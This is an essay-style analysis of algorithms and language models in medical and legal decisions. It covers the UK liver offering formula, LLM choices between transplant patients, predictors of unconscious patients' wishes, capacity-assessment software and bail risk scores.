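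A surgeon still decides, normally within 45 minutes, whether to accept the liver for the patient the formula has named, but she cannot give it to someone else on her ward. Surgeons often decline. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* found that the typical donor's liver went through two named offers, and that one patient had received 34 offers. Surgeons therefore have real control over whether a liver is good enough for a patient, but very little say over which patient comes first.

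### How the five-year limit can reverse the order

Suppose a woman of 30 and a man of 62 are both suitable for the same liver. The table gives each patient's chance of being alive at the end of each year. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity a year counts only if the patient is alive at the end of it.

| End of year | Woman, with the liver | Woman, without | Man, with the liver | Man, without |
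|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 80% | 92% | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 65% | 89% | 36% |
| 3 | 94% | 52% | 86% | 22% |
| 4 | 93% | 42% | 83% | 13% |
| 5 | 92% | 34% | 80% | 8% |
| Expected years out of five | 4.70 | 2.73 | 4.30 | 1.39 |

Her score is 4.70 − 2.73 = 1.97 years, and his is 4.30 − 1.39 = 2.91 years, so he gets the liver.

A lifetime count also includes the years each patient can expect after the first five. If the woman, having survived five years, can expect 27 more with the transplant and 6 more without it, her total is 4.70 + 0.92 × 27, or about 29.5 years, with the liver and about 4.8 without it, a gain of almost 25 years. If the man, having survived five years, can expect 10 more with the transplant and 3 more without it, his totals are 12.3 and 1.6, a gain of about 11. By this count, she gets the liver by a wide margin.

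With a transplant, both patients are predicted to survive for close to the five-year maximum, so their predictions differ by only 0.4 years. Without one, their predictions differ by more than 1.3 years. When most recipients are likely to survive for five years, a score capped at five years ranks people mainly by how soon they would die without the operation, and the risk of dying without it rises with age.

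### Younger patients and cancer patients

Attia and colleagues found this pattern in the real formula when they modelled the effect of a patient's age in a 2024 paper in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. Predicted benefit rose with age, and some older patients who were not ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for joining the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which six other patient groups also signed, quotes the paper. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often starts before middle age.

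After the scheme began, some livers that would have gone to younger patients went to older ones instead. But death rates on the waiting list also evened out across ages, which complicates the charge of unfairness because it means the earlier system had not protected all ages equally. The formula did not create the whole gap in waiting times, since younger patients had always waited longer, according to agediscrimination.info.

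The charities also objected that the score counts only survival. One patient they quote waited more than three years and by the second year could do nothing but nap on the sofa. Another, who received a transplant at 27, had planned suicide while on the list. Patients suffering this much can still have a fairly good chance of surviving five years without a transplant, and the score then gives their suffering little weight.

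For patients with liver cancer, both the score's predictions and what it counts seem to have been problems. In *The Lancet* in 2023, Attia and colleagues called some of the formula's output implausible and asked for more transparency. PSC Support records that the service had adjusted the formula because of an unintended consequence for cancer patients, and in April 2025 it was still asking whether the adjustment had worked. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a transplant, and waiting-list records usually stop when a patient gets a liver. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* recommends a single model for both groups, but acknowledges that doctors have yet to agree on whether to use benefit at all.

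### Outcomes before and after 2018

The health service justifies the scheme by its total benefit across patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the service expected to gain more years of life from donated livers and to have fewer people die while waiting. A simulation before the launch had suggested similar benefits, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and survival after transplants did not worsen.

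The longer record is less impressive. In the groups of patients who joined the list before the scheme, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that the figure has ranged from 6% to 12% in the yearly groups since then. The two-year figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after it. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

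So the scheme probably saved some lives, at least early on, and there is no sign that it increased deaths overall. But these figures don't show how much the score contributed, because the service moved from regional to national offers on the day it introduced the score, the pandemic disrupted transplants two years later, and nobody ran a national scheme based on need alongside this one. The complaint about age could also be valid even if fewer patients died overall, since a scheme can save more people in total while treating some patients unfairly.

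### The value judgement inside the formula

A formula that ranks patients by benefit needs a rule for how much each year of life counts. Survival records can help predict how many years each patient will gain, but they don't show whether a tenth extra year should count as much as the first, or whether a year spent too ill to work should count as a full one. The designers had to answer these questions, and the service has applied their answers to everyone on the list since. A surgeon who receives an organ offer sees which patient ranked first, but not the moral choices behind the ranking. The value-ladenness objection is that the scheme has delegated a value-laden decision to a formula while appearing to delegate only a calculation.

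Perfect predictions would not answer the objection here, just as they would not for the roofer and the accountant, because which of the two liver patients came first depended on whether to stop counting at five years.

According to PSC Support, the designers chose a five-year limit because they lacked longer-term data. If so, a rule that gives no weight to a 30-year-old's life after 35 came from a shortage of data and nobody had to defend it, which makes the objection more uncomfortable.

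Removing the five-year limit would not make the formula neutral. A lifetime count would favour the young about as strongly as the present score favours the old, and it would also favour groups that tend to live longer, such as the rich. Someone could reasonably defend the limit by arguing that people who need rescuing now have equal claims, however long they would live afterwards. But that is a moral argument, and patients could have contested it only if someone had made it openly.

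### Whether a written formula is easier to correct

Surgeons make value judgements too. Before 2018, each centre had to weigh age against urgency when it chose a patient, and nobody could test its judgement by changing only a patient's age. Researchers can do that with a formula, which is how they found the age effect. They would have struggled to find the same bias in the private deliberations of seven hospitals.

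The service has also corrected the formula several times. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports that statisticians updating the estimates got unexpected results and traced them to the choice of registration year in the baseline model. The service introduced new estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped considering in the formula whether a patient without cancer was in hospital.

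A simpler rule for heart transplants shows the same advantage, since parents could read it and so could campaign against it. When a donor was 16 or older, the UK's rules put children behind adults in the queue, and children waited five times as long. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that, after pressure from doctors and families, the NHS announced on 2 December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority from the following week.

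The liver formula has been much harder to correct. The charities complained in April 2025 that even the weight of each variable was unclear. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the official review that September, cites the review's finding that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. A mistake in a national formula also affects everyone at once. In September 2019, an untested change went live by accident and for eight days altered which patients appeared in the ranking.

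There is even some evidence for letting surgeons choose. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to transplant centres, which choose the patient themselves. PSC Support calls this a lifeline because doctors can use it to help patients whom the formula disadvantages, and wants to keep it until a revised scheme has proved fair. Discretion is hard to inspect, but here it let doctors compensate for a known fault that the formula's owners were slow to fix.

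According to PSC Support, the review recommended a score focused on need, with measures of quality of life, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a simpler design, a tool for calculating scores and a way for patients to appeal. Focusing on need would change the objective, which had been benefit, so the reviewers evidently did not think that better predictions alone would solve the problem. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had helped write the papers that criticised the formula.

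I think the inspection argument is right in principle, but the liver scheme earns only about half the credit for it.

### Language models choosing between patients

A language model has no written objective that a critic could read, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it favours. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. They compared the answers with those of people who had faced the same choices in earlier studies. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the preferences they found may be out of date.

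When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less with the majority about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients who had fewer.

The differences were larger when these considerations conflicted. In one experiment, 289 people compared eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally cared more about age than about drinking, but they might still choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Many of the models put drinking first. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages or health. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and two other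 Gemini models ranked the eight patients in the same order as people did.

Refusing every trade-off is an odd way to divide organs, because it implies that no difference in health, however large, could make up for a difference in drinking. The answers also don't show why drinking matters. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers using predictions about patients' behaviour to get more benefit from scarce livers, which would make drinking relevant only so far as it predicts how long the transplant will help. Someone who gives a drinker lower priority because he caused his own illness is judging blame instead. A model's choice alone could reflect either reason.

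The human answers are not a moral standard, because the respondents mostly came from rich Western countries and a majority of them could be wrong. But the experiment shows that a hospital that bought one of these models would adopt a priority between age and drinking that nobody there had chosen.

### Tossing a coin

People also disagreed with each other much more than a single model's answers varied. Across 14 choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority. The researchers gave each model the same choices 60 times, and for the eight models they list, between 0.2% and 6% of answers went against that model's own majority.

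This consistency is not a fault in itself, since two patients with identical facts should get the same answer whichever doctor is on duty. The danger is that a doctor who always sees one confident answer may not realise that one person in six would have chosen the other patient.

Dickerson and colleagues therefore let the models toss a coin instead of choosing between the patients. People used this option across most scenarios, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but much less than people. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

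Indecision can be a reasonable moral response. A person who tosses a coin between two patients may recognise that neither has the better claim, and the toss gives each an equal chance. Tossing a coin may also be a way of avoiding responsibility, and a real hospital must give the organ to someone before it deteriorates. But a lottery still decides who gets the organ, and a health service could hold one whenever two patients' predicted benefits were too close to tell apart.

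The UK scheme uses a random draw only to choose between lists of patients. Within the main list, the computer calculates scores to five decimal places, and if two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number goes first. A difference in the fifth decimal place is no evidence of which patient will benefit more, so in close cases the formula is about as arbitrary as a coin toss but doesn't give each patient an equal chance.

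Dickerson and colleagues then tried to train models to show the indecision. They fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people and tested them on further decisions by the same people. For comparison, they used the same data to fit a small neural network and a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. The table shows how often each model predicted the person's choice.

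| System | Choice between two patients | With a coin toss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Four language models before training | 54–58% | 41–46% |
| Best language model after training (Qwen 3, 14B) | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Small neural network | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | 77.6% | 64.4% |

Before training, the language models predicted people's choices between two patients only slightly better than guessing. Training helped a great deal, but the best of them only matched the decision tree. That is a poor result for such complex models, since a hospital could print a small tree on paper and argue about each branch. The trained models did start tossing coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed.

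### Who is said to be deciding

The kidney study found that the models gave more weight than people did to outcomes such as years gained. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) found a different leaning in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 208 short cases about rare diseases, each with two defensible next steps. Each step served a different value: the patient's welfare, avoiding harm, the patient's own wishes, or justice.

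All 11 models favoured justice. The researchers distinguished four meanings of justice: helping those in greatest need, correcting a disadvantage, sharing resources equally and doing the most good overall. The models overwhelmingly preferred equal shares to helping those in greatest need. Equal sharing can be a bad rule for someone with a rare disease, because her treatment may cost far more than an equal share and she may have no alternative.

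The models' choices also varied with who had the final say. They favoured justice when a committee decided, and moved towards the patient's welfare or wishes when doctors or the patient decided. Some of this may be sensible, since committees exist partly to protect other patients' interests. It may also reflect differences between the cases, because the researchers identified the decision-maker from the text of each case, and the cases that go to committees are probably more often about money and scarcity.

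If the effect is real, it makes a language model harder to hold to account than the liver formula. A patient's Transplant Benefit Score stays the same whoever is named as the decision-maker, so critics who find a bias in the score know that it applies to everyone on the list. A hospital might audit a language model with cases addressed to a committee and find one set of priorities, while its doctors get another when they ask as individual decision-makers.

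## Predicting what an unconscious patient would have wanted

When a patient is unconscious, someone else has to work out what she would have wanted. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, a 2024 paper by the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues, opens with the case of a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Medical staff revived her, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen, and six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed strongly about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

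*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not make their own decisions when important ones came up. An advance directive, a document in which a person says beforehand what treatment she would accept, is meant to cover these situations. But most people never write one, and many directives are too vague to settle the decision. A surrogate then usually decides, and should choose as the patient would have.

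### How often surrogates guess right

Researchers cannot ask unconscious patients what they want, so they test surrogates on imaginary cases. A patient who can still speak says whether she would want, for example, a ventilator if a stroke left her in a coma, and her husband or daughter separately predicts her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

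Surrogates' accuracy varies widely around the average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies of scenarios involving cognitive impairment, in which agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had already discussed preferences with the patient were 29% more accurate on average.

Surrogates may misjudge what a patient would want partly because they rely on their own values. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports an experiment by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues in which nearly 6,000 people read about two unconscious 85-year-old patients, one with dementia and one without. They thought the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment in 39.8% of cases without dementia and 21.5% of cases with it. Even when the patient had left a directive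 requesting treatment, dementia lowered support for it by 18.6 percentage points. People who would want the treatment themselves were also more likely to recommend it for the patient.

These people were not deciding for someone they loved, and the descriptions left out how severe the dementia was and how likely the patient was to survive. Some of the gap may therefore reflect reasonable guesses about the patient's future. Giving less weight to a written request is harder to excuse. Using oneself as a guide makes some sense when one knows nothing else about a patient, but surrogates are given the role because they are supposed to know more.

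### A survey and a digital twin

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor based on population surveys. Researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and what treatment they would want in different medical scenarios. A statistical model would find which characteristics go with which answers. If 70% of the people who resembled an unconscious patient had said they would refuse a ventilator, the predictor's estimate would be roughly a 70% chance that she would refuse it too.

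Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler imagined three roles for the prediction. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that applies unless someone has a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. The first role is decision support, but the last comes close to delegation because a grieving relative would have to justify overriding the prediction.

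Critics complained that this treats the patient as a typical member of her group. The personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 is meant to avoid this. Its developers would start with a language model, which has learned from a huge body of text how words tend to follow one another. They would then train it further, or fine-tune it, on one person's emails, blog posts, social media and medical records, making it more likely to produce the kind of thing she would say. Doctors or relatives could then ask it about a treatment. She could also add her answers to imaginary dilemmas and decide beforehand which of her data the developers may use.

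Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal that goes further than advice. Where a patient has no legally authorised surrogate, an "autonomy algorithm" using health records and social media would have the authority to decide, rather than family members. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, 2025) describes a race towards ever more personalised predictors, but no hospital yet uses one in ordinary care.

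### What the tests have measured

Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) summarises the first proof of concept, which Georg Starke and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people, who had said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used data that hospital records would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers split the participants into five groups and tested each model on every group after training it on the other four. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted the participants' wishes more accurately than their own partners did.

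Predicting 70.6% of answers correctly is a real achievement, but it is less impressive than it sounds because most people in Switzerland give the same answer. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports that 65.2% of respondents in the same survey programme wanted resuscitation. A rule that predicted "resuscitate" for everyone would therefore be right about 65% of the time. The samples differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best model was right about only five or so more people in a hundred than this rule would be.

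Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents knew that a 70-year-old who needs resuscitation outside hospital is very unlikely to survive to go home. Those who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. So a model can accurately predict what people say they want, even if they might have wanted something different after a short conversation with a doctor.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that a predictor should look for treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may not be what she would have chosen. For example, a patient with a morbid fear of needles might have refused a drip, but they don't think doctors should withhold one for that reason once she is unconscious. This is sensible, but the usual tests score a prediction against what people say they would choose, so a predictor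 that corrected for fear or ignorance would score lower for doing what its designers wanted.

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed and tested a full prototype of their design. The closest evidence is mixed. It comes from language models that were given some of a person's answers but were not fine-tuned.

Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of the choices of simulated cancer patients. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, points out that the earlier result came from patients with similar preferences, so it remains unclear whether a model can identify how one patient differs from the rest.

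The kidney experiments give some reason to doubt that language models can predict what a patient would have wanted. When Dickerson and colleagues showed language models 20 of a person's own choices between transplant patients, the models became little or no better at predicting that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted 82% of the others, or 76% when people could also choose to toss a coin. The language models therefore made little or no use of the information about a person that 20 choices contain.

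A study in Singapore was more encouraging. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people aged 40 or over train a GPT-4o agent to represent them in five scenarios about resuscitation, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in conflict. The participants and the agent agreed 86.7% of the time. But the sample was small, most participants were well educated, and they had told the system their preferences on the screen just before each scenario. Few patients arrive in intensive care having recorded such relevant preferences so recently. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project is now extending the prototype into a "co-pilot" that shows which values lie behind each recommendation.

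Earp and colleagues take most hope from a study in which Stanford and Google DeepMind researchers gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had the models answer a social survey as each person. Earp and colleagues put the models' accuracy at about 85%, and add that a predictor this accurate would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for instance, the models would have matched 68% of them, which is no better than surrogates' accuracy, though surrogates were tested on different questions. The 85% figure can't support the comparison with surrogates until someone tests such models on medical decisions.

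### Mistakes that nobody would discover

Unlike the people in these tests, the patients for whom a hospital would use a predictor can't answer, and Earp and colleagues admit that nobody can fully check its predictions for them. A patient may have left no record of her view. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can't tell them whether they were right. Even if she recovers, what she says then may differ from what she would have said before the illness.

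Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist, is developing models that predict what unconscious patients would want, using patient data from Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. He hopes for models that are right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as surrogates are now.

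Checking a predictor only against what survivors say would make it look safer than it is, because the check would miss patients who died after it wrongly predicted they would refuse treatment. Suppose it predicts that 100 patients would refuse resuscitation and is wrong about 30 of them. If doctors follow the predictions, all 100 die and nobody learns that 30 would have accepted. If it is also wrong about 30 of the 100 patients it predicts would accept, some of those 30 may survive and tell the hospital they didn't want to be resuscitated.

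Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that wrongly withholding treatment is the worse mistake, because doctors can't reverse it, and that designers should penalise it more heavily. If *p* is the chance that the patient would refuse, and wrongly withholding treatment is *k* times as bad as wrongly giving it, then withholding has an expected harm of *k*(1 − *p*) and treating has an expected harm of *p*. Doctors should therefore withhold only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 80% if wrongly withholding is four times as bad, and 90% if it is nine times as bad.

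A predictor that is right 70% of the time would probably reach 80% or 90% confidence for only some patients, so a cautious hospital would treat most of the others. Surveys of treatment choices don't measure *k*. Someone who fears years of severe brain damage more than death might set it below 1. The predictor would therefore need to estimate how each patient weighs the two mistakes, as well as which treatment the patient would choose.

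### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

Before Starke built his own models, he and Jox argued in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that even an accurate personalised prediction may fail to respect a patient's autonomy, her right to govern her own life. A prediction can match her wishes by chance. They think respecting her means understanding and applying the reasons behind her preferences, which only another autonomous person can fully do.

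Funer and Hempeler give a narrower argument, which I think is better. They borrow a point from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, that an advance directive is an act, like casting a vote, as well as evidence of what someone would choose. A patient who signs one has made a decision, and others owe that decision a respect they don't owe to even an accurate forecast.

Earp and colleagues largely accept this. They want predictions only where there is no clear directive, and reply that it helps to know whether a patient in a coma would want treatment even if nobody knows why, because surrogates are often wrong about the patient's wishes and may know even less about the reasons behind them.

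This reply works against the general objection. A daughter's guess about her father's wishes isn't an act of his will either, so the argument gives a reason to prefer directives to predictions, but not to prefer her guess to the computer's. The case is different if he appointed her, because that was his decision, but he could also decide to authorise a predictor. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want one used if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. However, people who never write a directive may not authorise a predictor either.

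In BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), the bioethicist Marco Annoni denies that delivering the "right" treatment amounts to respecting autonomy. He suggests that predictors could still be worth having because they honour a patient's identity and ease the strain on surrogates. This seems a more modest and safer defence than autonomy, although nobody has yet shown that predictors do ease the strain.

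### Old wishes and flattering data

Patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that only about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care stay stable over time. A system that presents outdated values as current ones makes what Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error.

Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor could include data from the last few weeks, whereas a directive may be many years old and a surrogate may not have spoken to the patient for months. This is a good answer for changes of mind before the injury, but not for those the injury itself would cause. A doctor interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2025) said that some people with severe spinal cord injuries report a better quality of life a year later than they had before. A young man who writes that he would rather die than lose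 the use of his legs may be sincere but wrong about how he would feel. A predictor can't learn this from his emails, because he wrote them before he had any chance to adapt. His relatives don't know either, but a doctor who has treated many such patients can at least tell them what usually happens.

Another objection is that people don't write emails and posts to guide their doctors, and that on social media many present the version of themselves they want others to see. Earp and colleagues answer that designers could use interviews, questionnaires and health records instead. They add that people also try to present themselves in a certain way when they talk about end-of-life care, for instance by stressing their family or religious values. To keep private messages from going to another company, they suggest running the model on a local computer.

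These are reasonable replies, but they make the predictor look more like a directive. A woman willing to sit through a long interview about ventilators and comas could just write down what she decides. One critic, Heidi Mertes, compares directives to a simple hammer that would have done the job more efficiently. Earp and colleagues point out that health services have promoted directives for decades with limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to get the care they want.

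The most promising idea in this debate may be a proposal from other commentators to have the predictor fill in a draft directive while the person is still well. She could then correct any mistakes and sign it, which would make it her decision rather than a prediction. Her corrections would also show how often the predictor had been wrong.

### What families would lose

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what she would have chosen. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision, which rejects the standard of substituted judgment. Some also worried that predictions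 could become an excuse to deny patients expensive care.

Patients may side with their families over a predictor. A mother might prefer that her children make a decision they can live with, even if it isn't the treatment she would have picked. Overruling the children with an accurate prediction of her preferred treatment would then violate a wish she cared about more. Prince and colleagues suggest that a personalised predictor could also estimate how much weight a patient would give to her family's views. That estimate would at least address the right question, but it would be strange to use the predictor to settle whether the family should listen to it at all.

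Starke and Jox argue that once a predictor has a better record than surrogates do, surrogates will be neither able nor permitted to disregard it, so the prediction will determine the decision and human control will be nominal. Earp and colleagues reply that families could refuse to look at the prediction, that hospitals should keep people responsible for the decision, and that families already have to defend their views when they disagree with doctors. They add that disagreeing with the predictor might help a surrogate notice that she is acting on her own needs or money worries.

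Nobody has measured how surrogates would react. Trials with diagnostic models suggest that people often stick to their own opinion even when the computer is right, which makes Starke and Jox's prediction too confident. But a doctor reading a scan can rely on training. A son deciding whether his father lives may be relieved to follow a number, and being allowed to ignore it won't protect him much if the hospital's lawyers have seen it.

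### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026) raises a more practical objection to fine-tuned predictors in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's data contain evidence of what she would want, someone should read that evidence directly. If they don't, the model will still produce an answer from patterns it learned from other people, and the family may mistake that answer for the patient's own view.

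Her alternative is a retriever, which searches a patient's messages for relevant statements and shows them word for word with their dates and sources. She illustrates the difference with the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived.

| What Alice's messages contain | What the fine-tuned model would do | What the retriever would do |
|---|---|---|
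| A clear statement to a close friend, a month earlier, that she could imagine nothing worse | Give the right answer, but hide where it came from | Show the statement and its context |
| Nothing relevant | Give an answer drawn from other people's views | Find nothing, or unrelated remarks |
| Years of religious objections to withdrawing life support, and recent private doubts | Probably repeat the view she expressed most often | Show both |

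Marchegiani is right that a family should see Alice's message to her friend, and that a model that can't show its evidence is dangerous in the second case. Her dilemma is less convincing as a general argument because evidence comes in degrees. A person may leave hundreds of small clues that would each mean little to a relative but together make one choice more likely. In the kidney experiment, for example, the small neural network learned from 20 choices that were all about other pairs of patients, so any person or model answering a new question had to generalise from them instead of looking up the answer.

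A prediction drawn from other people can also help. For a patient with no family and no messages, a population estimate about as accurate as a typical surrogate is better than a doctor's hunch, provided the doctor knows it is a population estimate. Marchegiani could reply that the older survey-based predictor is already a more honest way to do this, and she would have a point. That leaves the fine-tuned model for patients who left many weak clues about their wishes. It could be useful there, but nobody has shown that it works.

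The retriever has weaknesses of its own. The family never sees what it filters out, and Marchegiani accepts that it may miss relevant statements. It also leaves the family to interpret mixed evidence, and Nicholas's experiment suggests that they would read some of their own values into it. Privacy is the worst problem. In the third case, Alice had hidden her doubts from her family because she feared their judgment, and the retriever would show them the messages that revealed those doubts. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reader bound by confidentiality could look at the results first. That would help, but a stranger would then decide which of Alice's words count.

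A hospital could show the family both the patient's own statements and a population estimate with its error rate, keeping them separate so that nobody confuses the two.

### Certifying the person who chooses

*The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide*, Farrant's January 2026 article for Euronews, describes a different proposal. Philip Nitschke, an Australian physician who campaigns for a right to assisted death, wants software to replace psychiatrists in judging whether a person who asks to die has the mental capacity that assisted dying laws require. An avatar would talk with the person and then make the judgment.

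Assessing a patient's capacity is a different task from predicting her preference. A predictor estimates what she would choose when she can't say, while capacity software would decide whether a choice she has already stated should count. Assessors normally look at whether she understands her situation and can weigh the alternatives, so they can find that she has capacity even if they think her choice is terrible. Everything she had ever written might help predict her choice, but it wouldn't show whether she is capable of making it today.

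Nobody has independently validated the software. Nitschke says that early versions work, but he concedes that he doesn't know whether it is as good as a psychiatrist or what biases it may have. He argues for using it because, he says, psychiatrists bring preconceived ideas and reach different conclusions about the same patient. If that is true, it is a serious problem, but it also makes the software hard to test, and software that gives consistent answers could still be consistently wrong. For now, he hopes to run it alongside psychiatric reviews, which would show where the two disagree but not which was right.

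As with resuscitation, one mistake is worse than the other. If an assessor wrongly turns someone down, she can ask for another assessment, though she may suffer badly in the meantime. Nobody can correct a mistaken finding of capacity after the patient has died. Critics told Farrant's readers to expect this kind of error, in which a system mistakes emotional distress for informed consent. A person may speak lucidly even when treatable depression or pressure from a relative lies behind her request. A psychiatrist can check for these by looking into her history, speaking to people who know her and seeing her again some weeks later.

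Nitschke's proposal also fits badly with his objection to doctors giving people permission to die, because people would still need permission, from software instead of a doctor.

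## Predicting who will do harm: bail courts and police protection

Criminal courts, much like a hospital that checks its predictions only with the patients who survive, learn about only one kind of mistake. Soon after an arrest, an American judge usually has to decide whether to release the defendant until his trial on a promise to return, demand cash bail, which is money he must deposit to get out, or keep him in jail. The court learns whether he comes back and whether the police arrest him again only if he goes free, so nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done.

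Many American courts give judges a risk score to help them predict who will do harm if released on bail. Police in Spain use a similar score to decide how closely to protect women who report violent partners. American judges often overrule their scores and Spanish officers hardly ever do, so comparing them gives some idea of how much difference the right to overrule a score makes.

### A simulation of New York's judges

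The best-known argument for bail scores comes from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on arrests in New York City and compared its choices with those of the judges. If the model had chosen whom to jail, crime could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. Racial disparities could have fallen at the same time.

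To get these figures, the researchers had to account for not knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released. They relied mainly on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can have the model pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then count the crimes committed by the remaining 80, since they know how all 90 behaved. The two judges see similar defendants, so the researchers can compare this count with the crimes committed by the strict judge's 80. If the model's 80 committed fewer, the model chose better than the strict judge.

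This clever method provides no direct evidence about defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. For them, researchers must extrapolate from people with similar records, and the judge may have noticed something the records leave out.

The larger problem is that the simulation replaced the judge, while courts that adopt scores nearly always leave the decision to her. The effect of a score in practice therefore depends on how she uses it.

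### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants with scores just above and below the low-risk cutoff. Those just inside the low-risk group were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the scores did influence judges. But fewer than half of the people whom the guidelines recommended for an alternative to prison got one. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed about the same, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

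One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Age is among the best predictors of future crime, so young defendants get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that always following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

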